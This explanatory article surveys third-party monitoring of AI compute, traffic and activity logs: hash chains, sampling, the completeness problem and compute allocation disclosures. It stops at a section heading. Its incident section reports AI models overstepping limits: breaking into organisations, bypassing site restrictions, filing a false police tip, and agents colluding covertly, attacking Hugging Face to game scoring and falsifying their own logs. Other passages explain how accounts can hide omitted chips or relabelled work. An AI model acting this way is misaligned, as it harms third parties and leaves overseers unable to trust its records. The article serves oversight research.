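# Third-party monitoring of AI compute and traffic: the records, who holds them, who sees them, and whether the law should require them

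## Records of AI activity and who checks them

In third-party monitoring of AI compute and traffic, someone outside an AI company checks records of what the company's chips did and what data entered and left its data centres. Much of the raw data already exists, but outsiders seldom see it. Cloud companies, for instance, log chip use for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None had set up an independent technical way to check those figures. This kind of monitoring therefore exists mainly as proposals and early prototypes.

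### Chips, data centres and traffic

Compute is the processing power that computers use to do calculations, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). Most compute for AI comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Compute is measured either in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, or in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip used or reserved for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, totals are given in a common unit, often the Nvidia H100. The world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Estimates for single companies are much less precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at between about 1 million and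 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

AI chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and a big training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers requests. A workload is one identifiable job of either kind, or an experiment.

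Suppose a company called Alder owns one data centre with 10,000 identical AI chips. Alder is the operator, meaning it runs the workloads and makes claims about them. Technical papers usually call the operator the "prover". The verifier is an outside party that checks Alder's claims. The workloads Alder says it ran are its declared work.

Alder's customers send questions and receive answers over the internet, which is boundary traffic, or "north-south" traffic to network engineers. The chips also exchange intermediate results with one another, which is internal, or "east-west", traffic. Internal traffic is far heavier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits per second for a typical link at the edge of a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives about 100 gigabytes per second,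 eight times as much, for connections between servers, and terabytes per second for those of a single chip. Internal traffic is also harder to interpret. According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, much of it consists of arrays of numbers that mean little to anyone who does not know which job produced them. The boundary links carry the questions and answers themselves, mixed with file transfers and engineers' remote sessions.

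### Three kinds of record

A compute account shows how many chip-hours went to each use. In June, Alder's 10,000 chips could provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Its account might list 4 million for training a new model, 2 million for serving customers, 0.9 million for experiments and 0.3 million for idle time and repairs. If the total and the entries are accurate, Alder had too few chip-hours left for a second large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the term "compute accounting" for this method, in which the operator keeps a registry of chip activity, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A verified compute allocation disclosure would be a regular, audited report of the same kind. The obvious weakness is that a label such as "experiments" can cover many kinds of work.

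A traffic record shows what data crossed the wires and when, either in a full copy or in fingerprints of the data. A network tap, a device attached to the cable, could produce one without relying on Alder's own software. But a record of traffic at the building's boundary cannot show what stayed inside. Cankaya and Kryś's group acknowledge that their system would not directly prevent a hidden workload, but would only make it hard to carry the results out unnoticed.

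An activity log is a time-stamped record of what an AI system received, produced or did. Alder's might show that a customer's request arrived at 14:02 and that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, opened a database at 14:03 and deleted a file a minute later. Activity logs are the most direct record of an AI system's conduct, and the most sensitive, because they contain customers' own words. They may not cover the rest of the data centre, so a forbidden training run could occupy the next row of chips without appearing in the agents' logs. Alder's June totals could also look ordinary even if one of its agents was breaking into someone's server.

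### Recording, monitoring, auditing and testing

Alder keeps a record whenever its scheduling software logs which job has which chips, whether or not anyone reads it. Monitoring starts when someone watches the records as they come in, for example with an alarm that goes off if an undeclared job takes more than 1,000 chips.

An audit is more like a visit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. Alder's auditor might pick June, ask for the scheduler's files, compare them with the electricity bills, interview the staff and write an opinion. Brundage and colleagues say auditors could ask for material including compute allocation logs, records of training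 runs, and a reconciliation of the compute a company declared with the compute its systems logged.

Testing a model means giving it tasks to find out what it can do, such as help with a cyberattack. A test can show a lot about the model Alder hands over, but not whether Alder has another one.

Verification is narrower than an audit, because it checks whether a single claim is true, such as how much compute was used for a model. Writers use these terms differently. For Ansari, monitoring means finding out what compute is doing, whereas Brundage and colleagues use "continuous monitoring" to mean watching for anything that might make an earlier audit out of date. Not all verification relies on documents. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists four routes: audits by people, software trails that are hard to falsify, mechanisms in the hardware, and legal protection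 for whistleblowers. It adds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

### Hashes, hash chains and commitments

Alder could rewrite its June records before an auditor arrives in July. The standard defence is the hash, a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and a small change gives a completely different one. In practice nobody can recover the data from a hash, or find other data with the same hash.

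In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Here is one day of Alder's log. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters; a common real type has 64.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, job A starts on 6,000 chips | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 13:00, job B starts on 3,000 chips (Alder later changes this to 300) | b40a | e83d |
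| 3 | 18:00, job B ends | 29f6 | 51c7 |

The hash of entry 3 has changed even though the entry's text has not, because it depends on the hash of entry 2. If Alder alters the number of chips but leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch at entry 2. But Alder can also replace the last two hashes with new ones, which makes the altered log consistent. Then only someone who received the original hash, 29f6, on the evening of that day can detect the change.

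A hash handed over in advance like this is called a commitment. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also argues, about logs for AI agents, that an append-only log run by the operator itself may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator. It proposes storing the hashes elsewhere, for instance with a timestamping service or on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers hold jointly.

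Commitments also protect secrets. The hash 29f6 doesn't reveal jobs A and B to the verifier who holds it. With entries this short, a verifier could try likely texts until one matched, so a careful operator adds a long random number before hashing. In Cankaya's design, the operator keeps all the data and the verifier receives only hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the data behind them into a sealed computing environment for inspection. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the operator fails the check outright. The environment then reruns the declared workload to see whether it gives the recorded output, a step called recomputation. A different output is more ambiguous and calls for an investigation, because it may come from a false declaration or a technical fault.

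The verifier can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in a random sample of *k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which one record in a thousand is false. Checking 3,200 records would then have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the misreporting, however many records there are in total.

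That calculation covers only records that exist. Suppose that Alder never records job B. The log then has one entry, its hash is correct, the commitment matches, and every check succeeds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that leaving out a forbidden action changes neither the signed entries nor the outside copy of their hashes, so the evidence looks the same whether or not the action took place. It also cites an experiment in which researchers falsified an AI agent's record with 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Twenty-eight cases are few, but for omissions the hash chain's failure follows from the proof, whatever the sample size. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes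 completeness from its goals.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has left out nothing important. One authentic entry can prove that Alder broke a rule, but to show that Alder broke none, a verifier needs evidence that would have revealed any breach and that Alder could not edit or withhold.

### Four design questions

Anyone designing a monitoring scheme for Alder must decide what to record, who holds the records, who may see them, and whether the law requires Alder to take part.

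The main choice about what the records contain is between totals and detail. Monthly totals are easy to compile and reveal little confidential information. Cankaya expects them to fail against a determined cheat, because the total compute behind a model, or the split between training and inference, is weak evidence of whether a state is developing AI in secret. His system therefore captures evidence that can identify every pass of data through a model. He has in mind a treaty between hostile governments. A regulator who only wants to know what share of Alder's chips serves customers could manage with much less detail.

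The records could stay with Alder, or with the cloud provider if Alder rents its chips, or go to a custodian, a separate party that stores them and is responsible for their safety and completeness. If Alder keeps the data and an outsider keeps only the hashes, the outsider never receives customers' text. But Alder can still withhold an awkward file and claim to have lost it, so a missing file has to count as a failed check. A custodian would not have the same motive to hide files, but the data could also leak from the custodian.

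A custodian can hold records without being allowed to read them. For example, it might store files that it cannot decrypt. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors see confidential material under strict terms, give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and publish a redacted version. Cankaya would let no outside person read the data, and the sealed environment would release only a pre-agreed verdict and little else.

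Governments have so far taken different approaches to legal requirements. According to Ansari, the EU attaches obligations to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the United States introduced a reporting requirement above a compute threshold in 2023 and revoked it in January 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. None of the three requires the kind of outside record that would deal with omissions.

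### How the idea developed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was the first detailed plan for checking AI training through the chips themselves. The plan is now mainly of historical interest, though later papers still use its vocabulary. It proposed that each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, should save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments and store a hash of that copy. The owner would keep a full transcript of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes, and check that the declared training run had produced the saved copies. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

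The number of inspections needed is calculated with the same arithmetic as the sampling of hashes. If an owner has 100,000 chips of the H100 class and spreads a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations over a year, the run occupies some 314 of them. Each chip saves a copy about once in ten days, so a chip in the run has a 95 per cent chance of holding one from the past month. Inspecting a random chip therefore has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding evidence of the run, and Shavit calculated that 771 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching it. The method suits very large runs but becomes laborious for small ones. A run the size of the one behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is about thirty times smaller and would take some 24,300 inspections.

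Shavit presented the plan as a list of problems to solve before it could be built. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, and many lacked the security features the plan needed. Chips also had no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to remain exempt.

A year later the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, addressed the subject for ordinary AI products. Its examples were biased hiring software and deepfakes, not secret training runs. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes accountability as a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences such as liability or regulation. Its chapter *Information Flow* (2024) distinguishes "push", where companies send disclosures, from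 "pull", where outsiders obtain information from a system, subject to protections for privacy, security and intellectual property. Alder's monthly compute account would be push, and a verifier's demand for the data behind a hash would be pull. NTIA recommended a mix of the two, partly compulsory and partly voluntary.

Research on verification grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Cankaya and colleagues describe it as a recently emerged field and name three major research agendas, all from 2024 and 2025. Expectations varied widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged it difficult overall to prove that a data centre is not hosting a forbidden training run, partly because rerunning workloads requires a facility that both sides trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported that expert estimates for mechanisms built into chips ranged from two years and tens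 of millions of dollars to impossible. Partly for this reason, some newer designs have moved away from Shavit's trusted firmware. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on the cables at the boundary and contains no processor that both sides must trust.

In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two research organisations. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, reports that many of the methods discussed were not yet ready for use at scale. It singles out proving which version of a model is running as a task that is commercially useful and feasible with current techniques. Evidence about training, including how much compute a run used, was still a subject for future research.

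## Why outsiders would want checkable records, and the case against

The case for outside monitoring can be set out in four premises:

1. Holding an AI company to account requires facts about what its systems did.
2. The company controls those facts.
3. The company may hide them, or fail to notice them.
4. A record that outsiders can check would repair this at a tolerable cost.

None of these four reasons is about how fast AI should advance. Someone who wants faster development could accept them all, just as an investor who is enthusiastic about a company still wants its accounts audited.

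Outsiders clearly need some facts, but it is easy to overstate how many. The victim of a break-in can prove the damage from its own files without knowing how the intruder was trained or what it was trying to do. The victim does need to know who was responsible, and incidents at two companies in 2026 show that it may have to rely on the responsible company to find out.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of misconduct by the company's Claude models. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local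 agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some of the detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. Those reasons are reasonable, but without the names, readers can't ask the organisations for their side.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They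 then found it in the website's own records, marked as spam. It had never reached detectives.

So the police had the text of a false tip but didn't know who wrote it, and only Anthropic could connect it to Claude. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company discovered the tip itself, but only after more than two months. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

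More serious cases had surfaced over the summer. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (logs of what a model reasoned and did in a single run) and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations during security tests. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that none of the organisations had detected the intrusions.

The scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found them in August while assembling files for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found nothing else as severe. All these figures come from Anthropic, but the episode is still good evidence for outside checking, because the company discovered its omission while preparing files for an outsider.

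Companies do not always control what outsiders can learn about their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 security tests that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of them, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Because the institute ran the tests, it could observe this directly, and it published its own report on 4 August. But tests like these do not record what the company's models do the rest of the time.

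### The inquiry into the Hugging Face hack

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the exercises would be scored. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026), in an August article on OpenAI's findings, dates the activity leading up to the breach to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an earlier training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

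OpenAI reconstructed the events itself and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI supplied both. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, and got it several times, but they could not fetch anything from OpenAI's systems themselves.

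OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The quality of OpenAI's investigation was also out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important beyond what the report points out. METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this affected some judgement calls in the editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

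METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed them because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), and only AI could read them all in the time available. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model doing the reading came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR lists this among its limitations. Its AI analysts made errors that went uncaught for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. OpenAI's control over the data is a larger problem than the credits, because an investigator with $400,000 of its own would still have read only what OpenAI handed over.

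METR did test how complete the transcripts were. It drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts had been less complete, and OpenAI supplied a much larger one after METR pointed this out. The check is useful because two sets of records had to agree, but both came from OpenAI. Outside evidence supports one date, since the transcripts fit Hugging Face's report that it cut off access on 13 July.

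The inquiry also showed that a company may pass on a false record in good faith, a danger the four premises leave out. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents themselves had falsified some of the recorded actions. METR found only small and obvious attempts at this, but it could have missed subtler ones.

There is thus strong evidence that companies fail to notice incidents, but much weaker evidence that they hide them. Both companies disclosed what they found, though this is partly a selection effect, because an incident that a company successfully concealed could not be studied.

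### What an outside record would have added

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered old messages, but could not rule it out. If the system had sent a hash of each hour's messages to an outside party from 8 July onwards, METR could have checked the copy against hashes that neither OpenAI nor the agents could change. The hashes would not have covered messages sent elsewhere, some of which METR knew about.

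A compute account would have helped much less. Filling in a form takes very little computing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an evaluation OpenAI had planned, so both would have appeared under ordinary headings. A record of boundary traffic might have helped trace the attack, but the agents worked partly through a computing environment someone else had rented from a cloud company. A log of destinations could have shown the cloud company's address instead of Hugging Face's.

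The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for activity logs, and even there the cost is uncertain. The companies already keep transcripts, and hashes cost little to compute, but reading the transcripts is expensive. METR's credits come to about $300 for each transcript, although they also paid for experiments. Nobody would spend that on 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic began with a crude search for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Such a search finds only the kinds of problem its designers anticipated.

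### The argument from limits on AI development

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes a different argument, which gives compute accounts a much larger role. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants the leading companies to slow down. He argues that nearly any limit on AI development, short of switching the chips off, fails if some compute goes unmonitored, because a company can do the forbidden work there. Auditors therefore have to confirm both that the company uses the compute they can see as it claims and that there is no other compute.

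Suppose that Alder, the imaginary company with 10,000 chips, agrees to spend at most 10 per cent of its compute on AI research. In June that allows 720,000 of its 7.2 million chip-hours. Alder's account shows 720,000 chip-hours of research, and every entry is true. But Alder also rents 2,000 chips abroad that the auditor does not know about, and uses them only for research. They add 1.44 million chip-hours, which brings research to 25 per cent of Alder's total compute.

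Lifland applies the same reasoning to rules that do not mention compute. If Alder promised to wait three months before its own researchers used a new model, an auditor would have to check that no internal job was running the model, that no chips were missing from the inventory, and that work labelled as customer service was not research for Alder. A rule requiring all agents to run under a monitoring program has a similar weakness, since Alder could switch the program off on hidden chips.

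This reasoning applies even if you don't want to slow AI down. If Alder told investors that it devoted a fifth of its compute to safety research, anyone checking the claim would face the same two tasks. But Lifland's choice of what to limit does depend on wanting to slow AI down. He favours a cap on research compute because delaying only training runs would let unused software improvements accumulate, and these could then cause a sudden jump in capability or be stolen. Readers who see no need to slow research have no use for this cap, and a regular breakdown of every company's compute would be much less useful to them. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments.

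"Nearly any limit" is also too broad if it includes limits on products. A regulator can test whether a model on sale will help with a cyberattack without knowing how the developer divides its chips. Lifland answers that such a rule needs a means of enforcement, such as a halt to large training runs until the company complies, and that a halt has to be verified. A halt does need verification, but a regulator could also use fines or a ban on sales, which don't require counting chips. A cap on research needs much stricter accounting than a limit on the largest training runs, because two thousand hidden chips are too few for those runs but plenty for many experiments.

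### Compute as a guide to danger

Critics object that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows how this undermines legal thresholds, which count only the operations used in training. After training, a model can gain ability if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts at a problem, or runs with software that gives it tools and a lasting memory. Developers can also compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware. In the paper's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more work on each answer. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations falls between the two.

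Falling costs make the problem worse. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs $1 million to reach today would cost about $6,000 in two years. The estimate includes savings from cheaper hardware as well as better software, so it doesn't directly measure the fall in compute needed for training.

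Ansari still finds thresholds useful as a first screen, alongside model tests and monitoring after release. A full compute account also avoids part of the objection, because it covers chips used to serve customers as well as those used to train models. But falling costs affect accounts too. Suppose Alder's auditor tolerates an error of 1 per cent, or 72,000 chip-hours a month. If the whole 13-fold fall came from better software, those 72,000 chip-hours would do as much in a year as 936,000 do now. To keep the same assurance, the auditor would have to become 13 times as precise every year. The problem is less severe if the concern is the most advanced models, which still need very large amounts of compute.

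Moving the monitoring to the stage where models are used does not fully solve the problem. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a technically capable state that was running the models itself. The ratings are mainly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

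Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a more fundamental criticism in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He sees AI as a set of applications that grew out of decades of development in computers, networks, data and software, not as a single technology that governments can isolate and regulate. If so, governing AI in general through computing would mean controlling the whole digital system, with the surveillance that implies.

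The criticism is strongest against attempts to track a dangerous capability wherever it appears, because as costs fall, the regulator has to watch smaller and smaller machines, and eventually personal computers. The criticism is weaker against a scheme that covers only the few companies with tens of thousands of AI chips. Even there, Mueller has a point about the boundaries, since someone must decide which work counts as AI. Compute monitoring could help establish what a handful of large developers are doing, but it is badly suited to finding everyone who has a dangerous model.

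### Standards, model tests and incident reports

People can agree that a record is accurate and still disagree about what is acceptable. Anthropic and the Philadelphia police agreed on what Claude had done, but the company placed it among cases of minimal impact, while the police spoke of "real victims, grieving families". Compute accounts have the same limitation. If Alder reports that research used 40 per cent of its chips, nobody can call that too much until someone has set a limit. Defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that a sensible limit is hard to choose without figures, but the categories behind those figures already involve judgements, such as whether work that makes a model both safer and more capable counts as safety research.

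A more practical objection is that model tests and incident reports may achieve more for less money. The 2026 cases partly support this. The UK institute needed only 43 runs to expose serious misbehaviour, and Anthropic disclosed four break-ins in its own reports. But Anthropic concedes that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misconduct this severe. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered that model. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the incident. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for more than half a year, and the company could find it only because it still had the transcripts.

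Governments can also subpoena records, as the Alabama attorney general's office did in August when it sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over what it has kept, but someone must first know there is something to ask for, and it cannot recover deleted logs. For incidents like these, the cheapest improvement is probably a duty to keep activity logs for a fixed period and give their hashes to an outside party. The case for full compute accounts depends much more on whether there is a limit to enforce.

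## What the records would contain and how compute use is added up

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a compute account. It proposes that each AI company publish a verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen favour a limit, and want companies to move chips from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They published the plan quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

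The company would log every job, count its chips in a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, estimate how long chips stood idle, and publish the result. An outside auditor would then check it.

### Logging every job

The log is a database with one entry for each workload. Every entry gives the type of chip, the time window and the number of GPU-hours. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

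| Field | Research | External inference (customers) | Internal inference (staff and the company's own agents) | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner of the job | API key or login | API key | Owner of the job |
| Model | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | – | Yes, except under zero data retention | Yes, except under zero data retention | Yes, unless the input came under zero data retention |
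| Whether the output feeds into training | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Links to other jobs | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it | – | AI research jobs it launched | Workloads it watched |

An API key is a code that identifies the account behind a request. The links in the last row matter because AI agents can start jobs themselves. If an engineer at Alder, the imaginary AI company, asks an agent to improve a training method, the agent's reasoning counts as internal inference, but the 50 experiments the agent launches count as research. The links let an auditor connect the experiments to the reasoning that led to them.

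Companies probably have most of this information. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), they are likely to track compute meticulously, because it is expensive and a big training run takes months of planning and reserved hardware. Companies also routinely record single requests. As Ansari describes, Anthropic's interface returns each answer with a count of the tokens read, written and used for reasoning, and providers use such counts for billing.

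Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives a rough breakdown of its $8.9 billion compute bill for half a year, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of the money went to research and development, and less than a third, by the company's estimate, went to serving customers. Dollars are a poor substitute for chip-hours, since a company may pay different prices for the same chip under two contracts. The breakdown also doesn't show what the research was for.

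### Converting chips to a common unit

Suppose Alder has grown to 60,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, Alder has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

The ratio is partly a matter of choice, because a newer chip might do twice as many operations per second but move data three times as fast, so its advantage depends on the job. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that operations on chips of different designs are not the same unit of work. It also points out that the usual measure of how fast data reach a processor assumes a separate memory beside it. Chips from Groq and Cerebras have memory built in, so the measure doesn't suit them.

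A modest change in the ratio can shift the published shares by several percentage points. If Alder uses all its newer chips for capability research and none of its H100s, that research takes 40 per cent of its compute at a ratio of 2, but about 45 per cent at a ratio of 2.5. Dean and Larsen propose that companies print the ratios in each disclosure, so that readers could at least see when the ratios change.

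### Sorting the jobs and balancing the account

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen define capability research broadly, as any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This work includes running experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running any internal inference that supports these activities.

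Over two weeks, or 336 hours, Alder's 100,000 H100-equivalents provide 33.6 million GPU-hours. Dean and Larsen's sample split would divide them like this:

| Use | Share | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 21.50 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.38 |
| Safeguards (programs that check for misuse) | 4% | 1.34 |
| Other research | 4% | 1.34 |
| Idle | 7% | 2.35 |
| Customer traffic later trained on | 2% | 0.67 |
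| **Total** | **100%** | **33.60** |

Dean and Larsen describe the 2 per cent as part of customer service, but the shares add up to 100 only if it is separate from the 19 per cent. They include the 2 per cent in their headline figure of 66 per cent for capability research, because those conversations help to train the next model as well as serve the customer.

The sample has no line for internal inference, which the company divides between capability research and other research. That suits a cap, but other readers want the total for internal inference. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats a rise in that total, relative to inference for customers, as a possible sign that AI is taking over AI research.

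A complete account satisfies a simple identity:

chips owned or rented × hours in the period = GPU-hours of all logged workloads + idle GPU-hours

For Alder, 33.6 million equals 31.25 million logged plus 2.35 million idle. The check is only useful if Alder measures its idle time. If it instead subtracts the logged work from the total and calls the remainder idle, the account will always balance, and any job missing from the log will be counted as idle time. Dean and Larsen count as idle any chips that are switched off or not in use, such as spares kept ready for breakdowns and new racks that have not started work. Some cases are ambiguous, since a chip that has a model loaded and waits all night for customers could count as idle or as serving them.

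A false account can balance even when idle time is measured properly. If Alder leaves 10,000 chips out of the inventory and their work out of the log, both sides shrink by 3.36 million GPU-hours. If it relabels 2 million GPU-hours of capability research as other research, neither side changes. The auditor therefore has to check both the inventory and the labels, which correspond to the two tasks Lifland identified. Purchase contracts, leases and measurements of electricity use can expose missing chips, but they are little help in deciding whether an experiment was safety research.

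### Publishing the account

Besides the split, each disclosure would explain the method, list the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be selected.

The sample would catch large-scale mislabelling but could easily miss small amounts. If a tenth of the compute in this category had really gone to capability research, 30 draws would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project. If the fraction were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45 per cent. Someone would also have to recognise the project as capability research from a description the company wrote.

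Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires of large AI developers. They would later move it to a channel with real liability for false reports, such as financial filings. They expect liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves. They still see a risk that executives will lie or that employees will conspire without the executives' knowledge. A company may also drift towards whatever classification suits it without anyone deciding to deceive.

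### What an error of 6 per cent could hide

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that had to hold back its research would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure. This figure is their own estimate, and the procedure has not yet been put into practice.

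Their one-line summary of the estimate gives the percentage without a base, and the choice of base makes a threefold difference:

| If the 6% is a share of | GPU-hours in two weeks (millions) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 2.0 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Capability research, including customer traffic trained on | 1.3 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Everything else | 0.7 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The last column assumes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed. The first reading seems most natural, since every other figure in the account is a share of all compute. On that reading, Alder could misreport the work of 6,000 chips running continuously. If the same error recurred in every report, the misreported work would pass 10^25 operations in about seven weeks. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that many operations poses systemic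 risk.

An account with an error of 6 percentage points is good enough to inform the public about how a company uses its chips, but rather loose for enforcing a tight cap. If Alder reports 66 per cent for capability research and the true figure is 72, few readers would change their view of the company. Under a 15 per cent cap, however, Alder could spend 5 million GPU-hours on capability research every two weeks. Another 2 million unreported hours would put it 40 per cent over the limit while its published figure stayed at 15 per cent. A regulator could allow for the error by setting the reported limit at 9 per cent, but honest companies would then lose two-fifths of their permitted capability research.

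### Research that serves both safety and capability

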